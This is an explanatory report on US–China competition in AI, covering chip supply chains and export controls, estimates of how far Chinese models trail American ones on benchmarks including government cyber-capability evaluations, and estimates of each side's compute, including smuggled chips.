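# US–China competition in AI, and how sanctions push each side towards self-reliance

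## What does it take to build advanced AI, and where can a supplier be cut off?

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see it as a source of economic and military strength. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, which do the calculations AI models require, and of the machines used to make them. China has responded with a large state-backed effort to make both at home. The dispute centres on chips because a handful of companies make the best ones, and nearly all of those companies are under the jurisdiction of the United States or a friendly government.

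### The inputs to a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Building one takes chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. The first big job is training, in which the developer feeds the model text, code, images and other data and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a frontier model requires tens of thousands of AI chips. These chips exchange partial results throughout training, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data, so the connections between chips matter as well as the speed of each one.

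Inference is the running of the finished model for users. In its first stage, called prefill, the chips process the user's request, which is mostly arithmetic. In the second, called decode, they produce the answer piece by piece and read the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so the speed of the memory limits how fast they can work. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built one version of its newest chip specially for prefill. Epoch AI infers that this version uses a slower memory that a Chinese supplier can provide, which leaves the scarce fast memory for a second version. The computing power for training and inference is called compute. A developer who is short of it can train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer customers.

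Compute takes a great deal of electricity and money. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

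Chips are the input that a foreign government can most easily withhold. China can build its own power stations and collect its own data, and it trains many of the world's AI researchers. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Advanced chips, however, depend on a chain of specialised companies in several countries.

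### One AI chip, from design to data centre

A finished AI chip is a package that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory beside them store the data and feed it to them.

The work starts with chip design. Most of the world's spending on AI hardware goes to chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips, and Huawei sells its own Ascend series in China. Designers rely on specialised software to lay out circuits, and Washington can restrict its export too. In July 2025 the American software supplier Cadence Design Systems incurred a $95 million penalty for illegal exports to Chinese organisations that develop supercomputers for the military, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page. The Bureau, part of the US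 Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls.

A chipmaker then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using a lithography machine that projects the circuit pattern in light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML is not allowed to sell them to China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer of a chip several times to draw finer lines. As Chan explained, this raises the cost of each chip and sharply lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. It also leaves Chinese chips less dense. Epoch AI gives about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for the most advanced process that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has in mass production, compared with about 224 million for the process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

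SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the dominant foundry and makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC, according to ANI's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares include simple chips for household electronics, so they probably understate TSMC's dominance in making AI chips. Foundries label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The labels no longer measure the size of every feature on the chip, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

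AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from other factories. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of ordinary memory (DRAM) and wiring the stack to the logic die through thousands of tiny connections. Two South Korean companies supply most of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026). The main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, is growing fast in ordinary memory, and its share of the whole DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. HBM is harder to make, and Epoch AI judged that at the start of 2026 CXMT made too little of it to equip hundreds of thousands of Huawei's chips.

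Packaging joins the logic dies and memory. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers set several side by side on an interposer, a base of silicon with dense copper wiring, and put the memory stacks next to them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A fault at this stage can waste every expensive part in the package. Packaging capacity is also tight. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so when supply is short, an older chip made for China can displace a newer one for an American buyer.

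The last stage is the data centre, where operators wire the chips together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. Huawei links 384 across 16 racks to make up for its weaker chips. The site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, the network and the building also use power. A data centre can serve customers anywhere, so a Chinese company can rent American chips that never enter China. US rules began to target this practice, known as remote access, in November 2026.

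### Counting chips of different strengths

Some AI chips do several times the work of others, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips.

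Huawei's Ascend 950 can do about one quadrillion such calculations a second, and the H100 about two quadrillion, so one Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. A stock of 100,000 chips would therefore come to 50,000 H100e if they were Ascend 950s and 230,000 if they were TPUv7s.

The unit measures a chip's theoretical peak computing speed and leaves out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably fall further behind in practice than their H100e figures suggest, because Nvidia's software is far more mature.

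### Why a narrow step gives a government power

Suppose only one foundry can make a designer's chip. If that foundry must refuse the order, the designer can't get the chip made, and the data centres and model developers waiting for it go without. The foundry's government can force the refusal by threatening a penalty that outweighs the value of the sale, without owning anything or sending anyone abroad. If ten foundries in ten countries could make the chip, the designer could take the order to another one.

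Huawei was cut off when the first Trump administration barred it from having its chips made at TSMC. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, but American rules reach them all because their factories and machines depend on American tools, parts and software. The United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it extended that claim to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

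The rule can apply to foreign companies selling foreign-made goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 without a US licence, and agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty. Foundries and packaging companies have also become checkpoints. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets extra procedures for them when they handle advanced chips.

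A supplier's power to cut off a buyer is limited by stockpiling and smuggling, which Epoch AI says explain why engineers found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. The power also lasts only until the buyer finds a substitute, which takes longer for some production steps than others. China's CXMT is already expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory. For EUV lithography, Chan described a prototype machine in a Shenzhen laboratory that is probably still years from commercial use, and Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

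### The kinds of sanction

An export control forbids the sale of a listed product to certain buyers or destinations, or requires a government licence first. How strict a control is depends largely on how officials review licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though no longer the best, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Nvidia still needs a licence before it can ship an H200 to a Chinese customer, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

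The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist of firms and organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, usually with a presumption of denial. The restriction depends on the buyer, so Bosch committed an offence by selling listed firms sensors that go into phones, watches and cars. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities had been investigating over chips diverted to China, effectively stopping shipments to it.

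Financial sanctions typically freeze a target's assets and bar banks and companies from dealing with it. In the United States, the Treasury runs them. They are rare in AI, where "sanctions" nearly always means export controls and the Entity List.

### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main Chinese developers are the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai, and large internet companies such as Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning customers pay to use them over the internet and never receive a copy. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging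 Face, the main site for sharing models. This difference matters for sanctions because an American company can close a customer's account, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### What each government says it wants

Washington's stated reasons for restricting China's access to chips are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2022 and 2023 controls as limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing power, lists the uses of AI that officials fear: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Some measures have had a broader purpose, such as the December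 2024 rules, which aimed to delay China's advanced AI in general and to impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The Trump administration also wants the world to build on American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made promoting American AI abroad a policy in its own right, which the think tank CNAS (2025) observed was a marked change from the Biden administration's emphasis on control. The same plan called for features that verify the location of advanced chips, according to Defense One (2025). Selling chips to China conflicts with denying them, because an H200 sold to a Chinese company keeps a customer for Nvidia but also adds to the computing power that, under the military argument, China should not have. The January 2026 rule sets conditions meant to serve both aims.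 Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Beijing describes its aim in economic terms. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy, which calls for using AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government, and in cooperation with other countries. Its targets are over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The policy also promises support for domestic AI chips and open-source models. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities.

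That is a fair reading of the policy, but it does not answer Washington's worry. The State Council also asks for greater use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", and Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought the technology. A model that helps run a factory can also help run an army's supply lines. American officials have tried to separate civilian from military use in at least one case. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and videos for viewers, but it does not exempt general-purpose models.

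## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Most estimates through July 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. They vary because testers use different tasks, and developers can prepare for some tests better than for others. In the autumn the American lead grew on one influential index, partly because of new models and partly because the index changed.

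### How testers count the months

A capability gap is the number of months since the leading side first had a model as good as the trailing side's best model today. To measure it, testers give many models the same tasks, combine each model's results into one score, and look up when the leading side first reached the trailing side's current best score.

Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. At the end of 2025, the highest Chinese score in its data was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September. The first American model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a score of 146.8, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind when it came out. By the end of December the gap had grown to more than eight months, because no Chinese company had released a higher-scoring model.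 Measured this way, the gap grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it shrinks.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that range is below the score of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and the top is above the score of any model American companies had released by September 2025. Qwen3-Max could have been about nine months behind or slightly ahead, so an average over many models is a better guide. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American companies built every model at the frontier in that period.

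These figures don't predict when China will catch up. A seven-month gap means that the best Chinese model matches an American one from seven months ago. Chinese developers will reach today's American level in seven months only if they improve as fast as the Americans did, and by then American models will have improved further. A sudden American leap hardly changes the gap in months at first, because the best Chinese models still match American models of about the same age, but it does increase how much Chinese developers must improve to catch up.

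Epoch AI's figures suggest that closed models improved unusually fast in 2026. Since January the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months. This comparison is only a rough measure of the gap between China and America. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max.

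### CAISI's scale and the fourteenfold odds

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI ran it on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the set-up.

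CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, giving each subject area equal weight.

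Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds:

odds ratio = 10^((score A − score B) / 400)

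GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^1.15). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be about 60%. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the odds ratio could plausibly lie between about 11 and 18.

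The raw results show a smaller gap than fourteenfold. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times as high. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio, because both models tend to pass the easiest tasks and fail the hardest. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything from hacking to algebra. Fourteenfold is a fair summary of CAISI's results, but users should not expect a gap that large on every kind of work.

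Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it about four months behind. CAISI's earlier estimate of the gap was eight months, but the fall to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI used slightly different sets of benchmarks for the two estimates.

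### Cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyber ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can download an open model with similar abilities.

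The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, some suitable for technical novices and others for specialists with more than ten years' experience. AISI allowed each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

The longer figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has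 only a few of them and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

AISI also cautions against using its result as a forecast. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen.

The next leading Chinese model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, where models try to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest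 models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, so that conclusion doesn't extend to well-protected organisations. The assessment doesn't give the gap in months, and its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

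### Why the estimates disagree

Developers choose which tests to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick those that suited American models. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but when CAISI tested it on PortBench, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

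If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train on them by accident or on purpose, and the model's score then partly reflects memory. Testers call such a benchmark contaminated. PortBench avoids this because CAISI has never published it. The table gives results, in per cent, from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
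|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Public | 21.4 | not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

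GLM-5.2 is about six points behind GPT-5.5 on one software test, the public SWE-Bench Verified, and 36 behind on another, the private PortBench. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the tasks differ too. ExploitBench is public and still separates the models clearly, so a test's difficulty matters as well as its secrecy.

Some observers suspect that Chinese developers tune their models to the best-known tests. Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 was brittle in a way that suggested such tuning. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. According to *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, many AI companies in China and elsewhere buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, but Z.ai probably cares more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because they affect its share price.

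The mathematics tests, by contrast, no longer separate the models. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, but the difference was within the margin of error. A test is saturated when every model gets nearly every question right, and including it in an average makes the models look closer than they are. The wording of the instructions can then affect scores more than the choice of model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

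The gaps are smallest on Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one on Arena's scores. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction of how people would vote. With top scores near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. Many people ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes depend partly on style. The votes are also a poor measure of whether a model can finish a long programming job.

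The result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost about ten times as much. A Chinese model can therefore score above or below the same American model, depending on the budget.

Finally, most of these estimates count from a model's release, but companies often have models for months before releasing them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to the Chinese lag behind it. Governments can also interfere with releases. The US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns about a month before Kimi K3 appeared, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open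 AI model*. Public comparisons omit American developers' strongest internal models and any that Chinese developers are keeping back, so the gap between the two countries' laboratories could be larger or smaller than the gap between their products.

### The position in November 2026

Chinese models seemed to be catching up during the spring and summer on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. In April, GPT-5.5 led with 60 points, while the best Chinese open-weight models had 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 59 (The Decoder, *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*).

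K3 impressed users, including some at rival companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That would put it roughly four to six months behind, close to the formal estimates.

In September Artificial Analysis changed the index, removing a science test that models had saturated and doubling the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder to game. In October it added harder coding and science tasks and raised the private share to 60%. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was three points on the old version and 12 on the new one.

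Scores from July therefore can't be compared with those from November. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the version in use in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and 32 on October's. The greater weight on private tests explains only part of the wider gap. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has models do scientific research on a computer. Judging by the weights Artificial Analysis published, neither test counts towards the private share.

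Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2* page has the latest American score, 65 points for Anthropic's newest model on a slightly revised version of the October index. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 in October, so the gap is about 19 points. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights then, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range, scored 36.

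Artificial Analysis does not convert these points into months, and the tests are too new to have a long record of older American models' scores for comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. But on Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

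## How much computing power, money and electricity does each side have?

Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and its largest technology companies spend about seven times as much as China's on adding more. Its leading AI developers also earn far more from customers than China's do. China has a large advantage in electricity but too few chips to make full use of it.

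### Where the chips went

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI worked out these shares mainly from customs records, which show where most advanced AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package almost all of them, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

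The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which reproduced Epoch AI's figures. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip sent there had about half the computing power of the average chip worldwide. Many were Chinese-made, and many others were weaker models that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls.

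These percentages describe where the hardware is, but its owners and users may be elsewhere. For example, Chinese companies rent many American chips in Malaysia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted 2.8 million H100e available to China, including rented chips. That was about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Chips inside China made up 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. The two results are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

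Some sources give a much larger American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference in chips received. The number appears to come from the Washington think tank IFP. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, IFP's estimate covers only the computing power used for training. A country's lead in computing power for training can exceed its lead in chips if its rival's chips are weaker, scattered among small sites or busy serving users.

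*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. In its scenarios, the American lead in 2027 is about seven to one if the US government lets Chinese firms keep renting from American cloud companies, and 12 to one if it strictly enforces its controls. By 2030 the lead could be between three to one and 17 to one. The low end requires both permissive US policy and a successful expansion of Chinese chip production.

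### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, and it cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than a million H100e, more than ChinaTalk estimated in April for all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever sold.

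Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size from satellite images, company statements and a model of its cooling equipment. Turning fans on the cooling towers leave coloured smudges in the images, which helps show which buildings are running, and the number and size of the towers indicate how much heat the computers produce. Epoch AI estimates that the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. A second opened in May 2026 and a third in August, and Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of December, which would bring the total to 104,000 H100e.

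A fifth building should follow in early 2028 and will reportedly have room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that operators will fill only 76% of the space, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Each chip counts as about half an H100e, so the building would add roughly 37,000 H100e. The site would then have 141,000 H100e, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

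China may have more computing clusters than researchers have counted. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats the available data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

### China's four sources of compute

ChinaTalk estimated every source in one study, so its figures can be added together. It is 90% confident that the true value lies within each range.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
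|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A separate ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute it would take to train Chinese models and serve their users, and reached nearly the same total. Even so, the table's stated margin of error is a factor of ten. The totals also include chips that have since burned out.

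Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute. It sold about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip division came next with 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,000 Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute by rated speed, mainly because official Nvidia sales to China had paused. Worldwide, though, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

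Legal imports are the best-documented source, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Before the controls of October 2022, Chinese customers bought roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia then made special versions for China to fit the rules of the time, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H200, so the 1.5 million together count as 224,000 H100e. But its memory is fast, and according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. The 16% share in the table is probably too low for that kind of work.

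Most of the compute in the other two categories also comes from American-designed chips. Together with legal imports, they make up about two thirds of ChinaTalk's total. In October 2026, IFP estimated a larger total of 4.6 million H100e and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with American designs supplying about 65%, according to ServerNews. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million does not measure China's growth between April and October.

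### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on a study of both ends of the trade.

At the selling end, Epoch AI listed the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI guessed, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling had been detected, with 25% as its central figure. This gave about 530,000 H100e.

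The calculation at the buying end multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own shipments without a dealer, and including them raised the result to about 700,000 H100e. The estimate of 660,000 blends the two calculations.

Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the documented total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, but the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington later blacklisted, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's inventory found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly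 where the other 50,000 are. If most of the chips in these cases never reached China, the documented total would fall sharply, and the estimate based on it would fall too.

Trade statistics support the idea of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers may have hidden the shipments from Malaysian customs but declared them on arrival, since selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, and it covers only one route. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because two countries'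 records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers included the chips in much larger contracts.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 452,000 H100s. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the dealers in much the same way as CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it estimates that smugglers moved more chips, and partly because it assumes a larger share were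 newer, more powerful models.

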